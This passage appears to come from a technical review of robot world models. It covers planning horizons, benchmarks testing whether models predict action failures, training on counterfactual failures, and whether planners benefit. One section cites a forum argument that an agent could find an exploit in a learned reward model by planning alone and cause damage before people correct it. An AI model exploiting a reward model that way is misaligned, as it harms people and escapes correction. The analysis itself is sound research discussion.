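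loss ≤ (h_e − h) + 2h² · c

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from relying on an imperfect model. More data shrinks c, which favours a longer horizon.

Jiang and colleagues compare planning over a long horizon to overfitting. A planner that counts only the immediate reward always picks the same policy, whatever the model predicts. As the horizon grows, more policies can be optimal under some model, so model errors can change the choice in more ways. In a task with 10 states and two actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

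They tested this on 1,000 random tasks of that size, with an evaluation horizon of 100 steps and models estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best planning horizon averaged less than three steps and grew with the amount of data. Random tasks probably favour short horizons, because rewards are available in every state. A robot that has to carry a peg across a table before inserting it would lose much more by planning only three steps ahead.

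In 2019, Janner and colleagues applied the idea to policy training by starting many short predicted sequences from recorded real states instead of simulating whole episodes. Taken literally, their bound implies that the best length is zero, which means not using the model. They justified longer sequences by measuring how well the model's accuracy carried over to new policies. On Hopper, one-step sequences kept much of the benefit, and gradually increasing the length from 1 to 15 worked best. Sequences of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

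Later methods vary the length of predicted sequences by situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it in each state from a learned estimate of the accumulated error, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts it to estimates of where the model is reliable.

A planner that searches at run time shows a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only CEM's horizon, using the same trained models and searching again after every real step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at the usual 6.

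Shortening the planning horizon reduces errors that build up over time, but it doesn't help with the box. The box tips on the first push, so a planner that looks only one push ahead makes the same mistake.

Short horizons can also introduce a different error, because a system that predicts only a few steps usually adds a learned estimate of all later reward, and that estimate can be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the estimate gets 95% of full weight after 5 predicted steps but less than 1% after 500. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained policies from fixed datasets with predicted sequences that typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. They ended a sequence early if several copies of the model disagreed too much. Their method matched leading cautious methods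 overall and set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, while versions with short sequences failed because they severely overestimated value.

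## Testing whether a model can predict failure

Average error on held-out recordings can't show whether a forward model predicts failure, because those recordings contain few failures. A more direct test is to give the model actions known to fail and look at the outcome it predicts. No planner takes part, since the researchers choose the actions. Several groups published tests of this kind, or close to it, in 2026. (CureWM and WorldReforge, two methods for adding failures to training data, also come with tests of released models.)

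### Actions altered to fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, took action sequences that complete a task and altered them so that the task should fail. The tasks, such as putting an apple in a crate or folding a cloth, come from recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot and of two-handed manipulation. There are six alterations:

- halving the strength of the grip from 40% of the way through
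- cutting the hand's commands to 2% while the arm carries the object, so that it drops
- running the hand's commands ahead of the arm's, so that the hand opens too early
- shaking both arms during contact
- bending both wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees
- stretching the reaching movement by 30%, so that the hand misses

The model predicts one video from the original actions and one from the altered actions, both starting from the same image. Yang and colleagues define "optimism bias" (called optimism above) as the share of failing sequences for which the predicted video shows success.

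The score they compute is looser than this definition. A vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) looks at seven late frames from the two videos and votes on whether the outcome is the same in both. If most votes are "same", the case counts as biased. Some of the results for the twelve models they tested:

| Model | Input | Completes the task with normal actions | Biased with altered actions |
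|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | Motor commands | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | Motor commands | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | Motor commands | 18% | 87% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | Motor commands | 92% | 87% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | Motor commands | 54% | 85% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 13% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92% | 44% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 44% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64% |

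(2B and 14B are model sizes, in billions of parameters. "GR1" marks models with further training on GR-1 recordings.)

Further training made the small DreamDojo model much better at normal tasks, but its bias rose from 51% to 77%. Yang and colleagues blame recordings that mostly show success. The large model adds little support, since its bias was already 87% before the extra training. Most of these percentages are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 tests per model, so differences of a few points could easily be noise.

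The text models had an easier test because they received a sentence describing the failure, for example that the robot lets go of the apple before reaching the crate. Models that received altered motor commands had to infer this from the commands, so the text models' lower bias doesn't show that they understand physics better.

A video model prompted with text can generate a success even when the text describes a failure. In one recording, a humanoid tries to lift a milk carton and fails. Wan 2.2 received the first image of the recording and an instruction stating that the lift failed. In its video, the hand grasps the carton and lifts it cleanly, and all 16 sampled frames passed a check for distorted or missing objects. This is only indirect evidence about planning, because a planner's forward model would have received motor commands.

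The benchmark also assumes that the altered actions fail, although nobody executed them. An object will almost certainly drop if the hand opens halfway to the crate, but half the normal grip might still hold an apple. In that case, a prediction of success would be correct. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by executing their altered sequences.

### Why low optimism proves little

A model that predicts failure for every action has an optimism of zero, but it is useless. To notice this, one also has to test it on actions that work and count its false alarms, meaning the share of working actions for which it predicts failure. Four invented models show the difference:

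| Model | Optimism | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Always predicts success | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Partly separates the two | 20% | 10% | 0.85 |

The first three models are equally uninformative, although their optimism ranges from 0% to 100%.

How optimistic a model looks also depends on the threshold between predicted success and predicted failure. Xu and colleagues' LIBERO model scored successes and failures almost equally, slightly above the threshold. A higher threshold would probably make the model look far less optimistic, but the model would then reject working actions almost as often as failing ones.

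Wan 2.1 may be a real example of this problem. It has the lowest bias in the table, but it completes only 58% of tasks with normal actions. Yang and colleagues describe one case in which its video of the normal actions already showed a failure, so it had no success to repeat. They warn that low bias can reflect inability, and they advise reading the score together with a model's results on basic physics and on following normal actions. Wan 2.1's bias is also unclear from their human ratings, because the paper gives its rate as 50% in one place and 3% in another.

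The automated score measures whether the alteration changes the prediction, which isn't quite the same as measuring optimism. Because the judge only compares two videos, a model that always predicts failure would produce matching videos and count as biased, and a model whose videos vary erratically would count as unbiased.

The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but it found only a third of the cases that people labelled as biased for Happy Horse, so that model's 44% is probably too low. Khose, Zhang and colleagues compared video models for generating robot training data and found that no single vision-language model reliably predicts task completion. The models they tested as judges had opposing biases, and combining the judges didn't cancel out those biases.

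A test can avoid part of this problem by comparing several actions from the same starting state. Reka, an AI company, gives an example from Metaworld's button-pressing task in which five action sequences look alike but have real total rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. The model predicts a reward for each sequence, and the test records whether it picks the best one and how far its predictions are from the real rewards. The prediction error is needed because a model that guesses at random would pick the best sequence one time in five.

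### Replaying real attempts

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with what actually happened. Its recordings show robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. A typical recording lasts about two minutes and contains many attempts, about 40% of which fail. A world model receives the first image and the full list of recorded actions, then generates the whole video without receiving any more real frames.

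To score the outcomes, GPT-5.5 writes simple statements about the real final image of each attempt, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks whether each statement holds in the predicted image. The score is the average share of statements that hold. A separate alignment score measures whether the arm and the objects are in the right places throughout the video.

These are the results for five models on recordings of people operating the AgiBot G2 robot remotely, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

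| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole recording | Alignment, first 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 |

Four of the five models get nearly half of the statements wrong within 30 seconds. Some statements should be easy, because those in the fruit task also cover fruit the robot didn't touch. Scores for whole recordings are even lower, but they are less relevant to planning. If a model misplaces a cup in the first attempt, later attempts start from the wrong situation, whereas a replanning robot would take a new image.

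Duan and colleagues adapted the models to this robot with 1,779 recordings, in which about a fifth of the attempts were failures or clumsy successes, so a complete lack of failures in the training data doesn't explain these results. The new objects and lighting in the test recordings may account for some of the errors.

The model makes both optimistic errors and false alarms. In one example, the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the real gripper misses the piece of fruit. In another, the robot closes all the drawers, but the model predicts that one stays open. The overall outcome score combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often each error occurs. One could calculate the two rates separately from the recordings, which contain both kinds of attempt.

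### Accurate arms and wrong objects

In the drawer example, the alignment score was 80.8 out of 100, while the outcome score was zero. The arm moved almost as it did in reality, but the drawer didn't. When Duan and colleagues scored arms and objects separately, arms scored higher for every model and every type of robot. On the AgiBot recordings, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1.

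One likely reason is that the motor commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement also depends on contact, friction and weight. A gripper that closes on an apple and one that closes just beside it follow almost the same path, so the model can predict that path correctly without learning which one lifts the apple.

Measures of image quality can miss the mistake because the object is small. Suppose an apple covers 40 × 40 pixels of a 640 × 480 image, or about 0.5% of it. If the model draws the apple in the gripper when it is still on the table, two patches of that size are wrong. The other 99% of the image can be perfect, so a measure that averages over the whole image hardly changes. Khose and colleagues report that standard video-quality measures miss the errors that determine whether a policy trained on the videos will work.

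Better arm accuracy doesn't always bring better outcome scores, either. In a smaller set of recordings, where a trained policy controlled the robot instead of a person, IRASim scored 51.6 on alignment and 62.2 on outcomes, while GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7 and 57.0. The difference in outcome scores is within the margin of error, but GE-Sim's large advantage in alignment clearly didn't give it a large advantage in outcomes.

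### Failures of the right kind

A model can predict failure for the wrong reason. For example, a robot might drop a cloth in reality but reach for the wrong object in the model. Both runs fail, so a test that records only success or failure counts the prediction as correct.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same policy twice from the same starting scene, once in a simulator or on a real robot and once inside the world model. In the world model, the policy reacts to generated images, so its actions soon differ from those in the other run. The benchmark therefore compares how often each kind of failure occurs over many runs, and can't check the model's prediction for a particular action sequence.

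The largest part of the benchmark uses RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 runs for each combination. Two experts labelled each failure by type and by the stage of the task where it occurred. A policy fails at planning if it chooses the wrong target or order, and at execution if it chooses correctly but, for instance, drops the object.

The type score is the average error in the model's predicted rates of the two failure types. Suppose a policy has execution failures in 40% of real runs and planning failures in 10%, but the model predicts 20% and 30%. The total failure rate is 50% in both cases, but the type error is 20 percentage points. For the seven models tested, the average error ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Running the real simulator a second time gave an error of 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the models' error.

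The models were even worse at predicting the stage at which policies fail. Zhang and colleagues checked whether policies that often fail at a given stage in reality also do so in the model. The average correlation was between −0.12 and 0.10 for the seven models, compared with 0.90 for a repeat of the real simulator. DW05 was the best model at predicting which policies succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.60, but its correlation for stages was only 0.05.

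One policy's runs on a task of ordering blocks by size show how this can happen:

| Where the runs took place | Failed while grasping the small block | Failed while placing it | Failed at any labelled stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real simulator | 66% | 16% | 88% |
| BWM | 66% | 10% | 100% |
| DW05 | 20% | 24% | 86% |
| A2World | 20% | 44% | 90% |
| DreamDojo | 6% | 46% | 76% |

DW05 and A2World predict almost the right total number of failures, but most of the failures they predict occur at the wrong stages. An engineer who relied on A2World would work on how the robot places the block, when the main problem is grasping it. BWM matches the grasping failures on this task, but its average stage-level correlation is only about 0.05.

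None of the models in this table greatly overestimates success on this task, and every run in BWM fails. Some of the failures inside the models may be unrelated to physics, since distorted images can also make a policy fail. The type and stage scores count frequencies over all runs, so they also get worse whenever a model has the wrong total failure rate.

The benchmark also includes thresholds like the one at which the box tips. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes in RoboTwin between which a policy's real success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They ran the policy on both scenes in each of the seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the policy's success rate changed less in the model than it really did. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced real success from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted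 no change, and four predicted an improvement. A planner or policy using these models would have little warning that a small change in the scene could make it fail.

### A walker on a slippery floor

A movement that normally works can also fail because the surroundings change. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) studied this with DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker, varying the friction of the surfaces from 0.1 to 1.7 times normal. The walker's average reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth, as its gait collapsed.

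To see whether the model's imagined motion changed too, they compared every state with a simple extrapolation:

error = average of ‖ x_{t+1} − k(x_t) ‖²

Here x contains the body's height and vertical speed, and k(x_t) is the state one step later if the body keeps moving at the same speed. A body that glides has an error of zero. In real walking, the error is higher because each footfall changes the vertical speed. The error should respond to friction as the real motion does, but a high value isn't a mistake in itself.

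Over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds, a tenfold drop in friction raised this measure by about two thirds in the simulator but by only about 2% in the model's imagined motion, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The simulator's motion also had sharp spikes at footfalls, and their timing shifted with friction. The imagined motion was smooth at every level of friction after the first step or two.

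Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model continues positions and speeds without representing the forces behind them. The missing spikes support this, but the flat response to friction is weaker evidence, because the model is not given the friction. It starts from five real observations, which cover an eighth of a second and less than one stride, and predicts the rest. Even a person might not recognise a slippery floor from that. The researchers also trained a model on the full range of friction, and its predicted motion responded just as little to friction, but it too started from only five observations.

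Another problem is that the measure is about 30 times as large in the model as in the simulator at this horizon. If slipping added the same absolute amount to both, the model's value would rise by only 1% to 2%, too little for the test to detect. The policy also chooses its actions separately in the simulator and in the model, so the two action sequences can differ. Schäfer and colleagues suggest replaying identical actions in both and giving the model longer observations. Until someone does this, the result doesn't distinguish a model that can't predict slipping from one that was given no evidence that the floor was slippery.

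### Errors that only a search would find

All of these tests use actions from people, trained policies or hand-written alterations. A planner favours actions that the model overrates, so the error rate on a fixed set of actions can be a poor predictor of how often a planner will exploit the model.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidate plans, of which 100 would work. It uses the best of the four invented models, with an optimism of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The model predicts success for 90 of the working plans and 180 of the 900 failing ones, so two thirds of the plans it approves would fail. The planner picks the approved plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it succeeds only if that plan is one of the 90 that work, however accurate the model is about the others. The two rates don't measure how the model ranks the plans it approves, so they can't show whether the planner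 will succeed.

The search can also find errors that no test covered, as CEM did on Wall. A list of altered grasps or recorded attempts might not include anything like the oversized actions CEM used there. Other errors might never affect the plan. For example, a model could wrongly predict success for a gripper that opens halfway to the crate, but the planner might always find a normal carrying motion with a better predicted score. To learn which errors a planner finds, researchers have to run the search and execute the plan it returns.

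## Adding failures to the training data

If a model overrates bad actions because its training data contain few failures, adding more may help, but the kind of failure seems to matter as well as the number. The official LIBERO data already contained 300 failures, and the model trained on them still predicted success for 79% of failing actions.

### Altering demonstrations until they fail

Xu and colleagues make failures out of successes. Their method, CureWM, has five steps:

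1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as the start of the grasp.
2. From that moment on, alter the actions in one of six ways, at several levels of severity. (The alterations, such as a weak grip or a tilted wrist, come from MIRABENCH.)
3. Execute every altered sequence from the original starting situation and record the outcome.
4. Keep both the failures and the sequences that still succeed.
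5. Continue training the released model on these recordings and its original data, with its original loss.

A failure made this way is called a counterfactual failure. It is paired with a success that starts from the same situation and has the same actions up to the alteration.

Step 3 matters because most altered sequences still work. Of the 1,680 in the team's main test set, only 484 failed. With a weakened grip, none of 56 sequences failed at severity 0.4, but 40 of 56 failed at 0.6. Grip strength therefore has a threshold much like the one at which the box tips. When Xu and colleagues skipped the check and labelled every altered sequence as a failure, the model learned to give low scores to working actions too.

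A second proof in their paper shows why pairs should help. Suppose the data contain one success and one failure from the same situation, and the loss for each is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that ignores actions has to predict the same chance of success for both. Its best prediction is 50%, which gives a total loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success for the action that worked and 10% for the one that failed has a total loss of about 0.21. Ignoring the action therefore raises the loss when the data contain pairs, which it didn't do with one action per situation. The released models train on different losses, so the proof only motivates the method.

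### Results on LIBERO

The model they retrained comes from *Cosmos Policy* (2026), in which a single network proposes actions, predicts the resulting images and scores the outcome. The new data came from just 27 demonstrations in one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. These yielded 810 altered sequences, 242 of which failed. A control model received the same number of training steps on the official data alone. Each cell shows the control model's result, then CureWM's:

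| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the control model could not tell working actions from failing ones at all, while the retrained model did so fairly well. The retrained model also wrongly predicted failure more often for actions that work, so part of the drop in optimism is a general shift towards predicting failure. The 30% is from the best of four training runs. The others ended at 38%, 41% and 43%, and the mean of all four is 38%.

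The model looks cautious on LIBERO-10, with an optimism of 2.5%, but it is useless because it scores nearly every action below 0.5, including 99% of those that work. Its training may explain the low scores. The model learned to discount a success by 1% for each remaining step, so even a certain success about 70 steps away scores only 0.5.

Retraining helped with some alterations much more than others. These are the results for LIBERO-Goal:

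| Alteration | Failures in the new training data | AUROC, control | AUROC, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 67 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Wrist tilt | 57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Weak grip | 56 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Shaking during contact | 32 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Overshooting the approach | 23 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Slip while carrying | 7 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The three alterations with the most training failures account for nearly all of the improvement. But the false-alarm rate for wrist tilt rose from 35% to 68%, which suggests that the model partly learned to treat any tilted wrist as a failure. It can't have learned only that, because its average AUROC also rose from 0.54 to 0.71 when Xu and colleagues compared sequences with the same alteration at the same severity.

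A planner may find a kind of failure that nobody thought to include. To test for this, the team left out all examples of one alteration at a time and retrained. Optimism about early release still fell by about half, but optimism about wrist tilt fell only slightly on one group of failures and rose from 58% to 70% on another. Training on some kinds of failure therefore doesn't always reduce optimism about a kind that was left out.

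### Counterfactual failures and a policy's own failures

Robots also fail on their own, and recording those failures would take less effort than creating counterfactual ones. Xu and colleagues compared the two sources. They ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and got 238 failures, 62% of them on two of the ten tasks. They then retrained one model with 140 of these failures and another with 140 counterfactual failures, matching the number per task. Both models also received the same 580 successful altered sequences and the same amount of training.

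| Failures added | Average score, failing actions | Average score, working actions | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79% |
| 140 policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 67% |
| 140 counterfactual failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 47% |

Adding the policy failures lowered optimism by 12 percentage points, but mostly by lowering every action's score. Adding the counterfactual failures lowered the scores of failing actions and left those of working actions almost unchanged.

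This fits the argument about pairs. About half of the policy failures had a matching success from the same starting position, but their actions already differed at the first step, so the recordings don't show which difference mattered. All of them also ended by running out of time, so it's unclear when the mistake happened.

However, the test favours the counterfactual data because the test failures came from the same six alterations as the training failures. A policy's own mistakes may look quite different. Testing both models on new policy failures would show how much of the advantage comes from this similarity. Xu and colleagues don't claim that policy failures are useless, and they note that the two sets also differ in type and timing.

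### On a robot arm

The method also worked on a real Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The team retrained Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video, on 90 executed failures, 24 altered sequences that succeeded and 31 ordinary demonstrations. They retrained the control model on only the 31 demonstrations.

In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, the control model's prediction looked more like a success than a failure in 27 of 30 cases. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30, and the AUROC for detecting failures rose from 0.67 to 0.90. In one of the tests, human raters counted 8 apparent successes out of 15 with the control model and none with CureWM.

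The extra successes alone don't explain the change, because a model trained on the control data plus just those 24 sequences still made success-like predictions in all 15 cases of the first test. The samples are small, though, and the repair seems to be specific to the task, since training on cup failures did not make the model better at predicting failures when the arm picked up a cube.

### Grasps that go wrong in simulation

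Failures are easier to collect in a simulator because no real equipment breaks. Zhao and colleagues used one to build Reforge, a set of 62,125 simulated grasping trajectories with 96 objects. They started from grasps that work, then shifted the gripper, rotated it or changed when it closed. The simulator records exactly where the object goes, so the data show both that a grasp failed and how, for example, a bottle rolled away.

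Their training method, WorldReforge, also changes the loss. An ordinary video loss averages over the whole image, in which the object may be tiny. WorldReforge adds a term for the region around the object:

region loss = Σ M_p · error_p² / Σ M_p

The weight M_p is 1 if location p is inside the region and 0 if it is outside. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes a small object count as much as a large one. Another added term trains the network to track fixed points on the object's surface from frame to frame.

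Error here is the distance in pixels between the object's predicted and real positions. Before this training, none of the five video models had an error more than 10.4% below that of a prediction that just repeats the first frame. The training reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error by 28.2%, from 9.07 to 6.51 pixels. Most of this improvement came from the new data, which reduced the error by 24.9% even with the ordinary loss. LingBot-VA improved about as much as Cosmos3 Nano. DreamDojo's error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, although it got better at predicting the gripper.

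Planning mostly depends on predicting how the results of two actions differ. Zhao and colleagues took 100 pairs of executions that start from the same image and compared the predicted difference between the two futures with the real one. Cosmos3 Nano's error was originally 21% higher than that of a baseline that repeats the starting image and so predicts no difference. After training, its error was 31% lower than the baseline's.

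### What failures teach and what successes teach

To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues trained Cosmos3 Nano on equally large sets of clips with different contents. In the failed clips, the gripper touches the object without securing it, either while closed or while still open. The numbers are errors in the object's position, in pixels:

| Training clips | Test: closed-gripper failures | Test: open-gripper failures | Test: successful holding | All tests |
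|---|---|---|---|---|
| All successful holding | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

Examples of failed contact teach the model how an object moves when pushed, and examples of successful holding teach it that a gripped object stays in the hand. Replacing half of the successes with closed-gripper failures reduced error on such failures by 18% but increased error on successful holding by 3%. A model trained only on failures might therefore underrate good grasps, although nobody tested this.

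The table also suggests that much of the headline improvement has little to do with failure. Training on successful holding alone reduced the overall error from 9.07 to 7.70 pixels, or 15%, presumably because the model became familiar with the simulator's robot and objects. Adding closed-gripper failures reduced it by a further 8%. In the main experiment, the error also fell more on ordinary clips (37%) than on clips that involve failure (21%).

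The training used no real video, yet predictions of real failed grasps also improved. The squared error over the whole image fell by roughly 15%. The object covers only a small part of the image, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the model predicts the object.

Other groups have started to train or test world models on failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested existing models on 100 ordinary and 100 failed trajectories from a real robot, and found that they consistently predict the failed ones less well. *ProWorld* (2026) mixes simulated failures with demonstrations and policy runs, so that its model can evaluate policies. *OnlineWM* (2026) uses a simulator to find actions whose effects its model gets wrong, then collects alternatives to those actions and trains on them.

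### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Engineers choose the failures in CureWM and Reforge, but a planner may go somewhere else. One could instead collect data wherever the planner goes. Agrawal and colleagues call this online world modelling:

1. Take the start and the goal from a recorded trajectory.
2. Let the planner find a plan with the current model.
3. Execute the plan in the simulator and record what really happens.
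4. Add the recording to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The procedure adapts DAgger, a well-known method for training policies on their own mistakes. It seems ideal for hacked plans, since every one the planner finds becomes a training example with the correct outcome. They tested it with DINO-WM and a gradient-based planner that searches again as it goes:

| Model and planner | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
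|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient planner | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Retrained on executed plans, gradient planner | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, gradient planner | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Original model, CEM | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining on executed plans helped on only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient planning work, because the predicted cost stays as rugged as before. Executed plans may still help a CEM planner, which doesn't use gradients.

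Their other method, adversarial world modelling, did much better and needs no simulator. It looks for small disturbances δ to the recorded features and actions that increase the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

loss = max over δ of ‖ f(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_{t+1} ‖²

This smooths the predicted cost, but it also trains the model to expect the same result from slightly different actions, which is wrong at a threshold. Suppose a recorded push at 5.5 cm slides the box, and the disturbance raises the push to 6.5 cm. The box would now tip, but the model learns that it slides. CureWM's pairs instead train the model to expect that a changed action can change the outcome. Agrawal and colleagues found that disturbances that are too large make planning worse. Their simulated tasks involve mazes, pushing, an arm, rope and loose grains,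 and none depends on a failure as abrupt as tipping. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a task that does.

### Asking people which prediction looks real

All of these methods have to execute failures somewhere before adding them to the training data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a repair that needs no execution, in which a person picks the more realistic of two short predictions from the model. Most people can't demonstrate expert driving, but they can recognize an unrealistic prediction, such as a car passing through a wall.

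People comparing a model's predictions have to be asked which one is more realistic. In a maze, a model might predict that one route reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, and that another takes seven steps by going around it. Someone asked which route is better might choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

For predictions of a single step, the model's implied chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

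P(A preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities the model gives to the two outcomes. If it gives 0.3 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, its chance of agreeing with the person is one in three. Training raises that chance by shifting probability towards stopping.

One comparison carries little information. Without further tricks, it took about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore trains three copies of the model and asks mainly about situations in which they disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of transitions that the model predicts correctly rose as follows:

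| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random questions made it worse. A program that knew the true rules answered all the questions, so the experiments don't show how well the method copes with human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the repair also reduced the model's uncertainty, but they did not check whether a planner exploits the repaired model less.

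The method can miss two kinds of error that matter for robots. It finds errors through disagreement between copies of the model, but copies trained on the same data can share an error, as they would with the wrong position labels on Wall. It can also miss errors that look plausible. A video of the box sliding smoothly after a push at 9 cm looks normal, and only someone who knew the friction could tell that it was wrong. The paper targets only obvious violations, such as objects that pass through walls.

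### Failures that allow no second attempt

One could argue that these precautions are unnecessary because the robot can start working with an imperfect model. Whenever a plan fails, engineers add the result to the data and retrain the model, so each exploit would last only until somebody noticed it.

An online forum post answers this objection for a related problem, learned reward models. In the post's example, the agent has an accurate world model, but its reward comes from a network that people correct over time. Corrections work as long as the agent discovers exploits by trying them. If it can find an exploit by planning alone, it may do the damage the first time it carries out the plan, before anyone can correct the network.

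The argument also applies to forward models, because their planners choose plans that nobody has tried. Schneider's cart crashed on a path that the model rated as the best available. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person. That was a wrong prediction, but nothing suggests that a search selected the plan because of the error.

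Correcting the model can also take several failures. Suppose the robot from the earlier example can push the box at any whole number of centimetres up to 9, and retraining corrects the model's prediction only for the height just tried. The box tips at 9 cm. The model now rates 8 cm best, because it predicts a miss of only 0.4 cm there, so the robot tries that and the box tips again. It also tips at 7 cm. At 6 cm it may slide or tip, and 5 cm is the first safe height the robot reaches. A model that generalised from the first accident would need fewer attempts.

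The objection is mostly right for boxes, because somebody can stand a box up again in seconds. It doesn't hold for a glass on a hard floor or a person in the way. Failures there have to come from a simulator, or from replaceable objects like the cups in the robot-arm experiment. But people choose those failures, and the planner may still find one they left out.

### Do planners succeed more often?

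Better failure prediction should help a planner reject bad plans, but the evidence for this is thin.

CureWM reports the most detailed results, and they are discouraging. Xu and colleagues tried a simple form of planning in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. The policy proposed several action sequences, and the robot executed the one with the highest predicted value. This did not improve success by a statistically significant amount. When the network acted directly, without choosing among candidates, training on failed grasps made it worse at first. After 5,000 training steps, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed double doors in 23, down from 30. Most of the loss disappeared with longer training. On LIBERO, the network acting directly succeeded 96.6% of the time with CureWM and 96.8% with the control model, but scores this high left little room for improvement.

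The drop in RoboCasa may not apply to a separate forward model, which only predicts outcomes. The network in RoboCasa also proposes actions, so failed recordings partly train it to repeat the failed actions. When the team removed that part of the loss, success rose to 20 out of 30 for the drawer and 30 out of 30 for the doors.

*Cosmos Policy* gives the most direct positive example, in which a two-armed robot had to close a ziploc bag. A model trained only on demonstrations failed to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider. After further training on the policy's own runs, the model predicted the slip more accurately, and the robot eventually completed the task. *Cosmos Policy* attributes the success to more effective planning, but one episode isn't enough to measure how much the better prediction helps on average.

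*FACT* (2026) trains a model to predict future video and task progress, using data that includes failed runs. Its results in simulation and on real two-armed robots improve as the share of failure data grows. The model's progress score can also rank candidate actions before the robot moves. But the model learns to propose actions too, so the improvement may come from better proposals rather than better choices among candidates.

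Policies trained inside a world model benefit somewhat when failures are added to the model's training data. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed PushT trajectories to the data for a model that had predicted false successes for noisy actions. The false successes became rarer, and the average success of policies trained in the model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, a difference smaller than the variation the paper reports. The same failures made an ordinary imitation policy worse because it copied them. *VLAW* (2026) reports a larger effect on a real robot. It improved a world model using recordings of the policy's own attempts, and training the policy on data generated by this model raised success by 11.6 percentage points.

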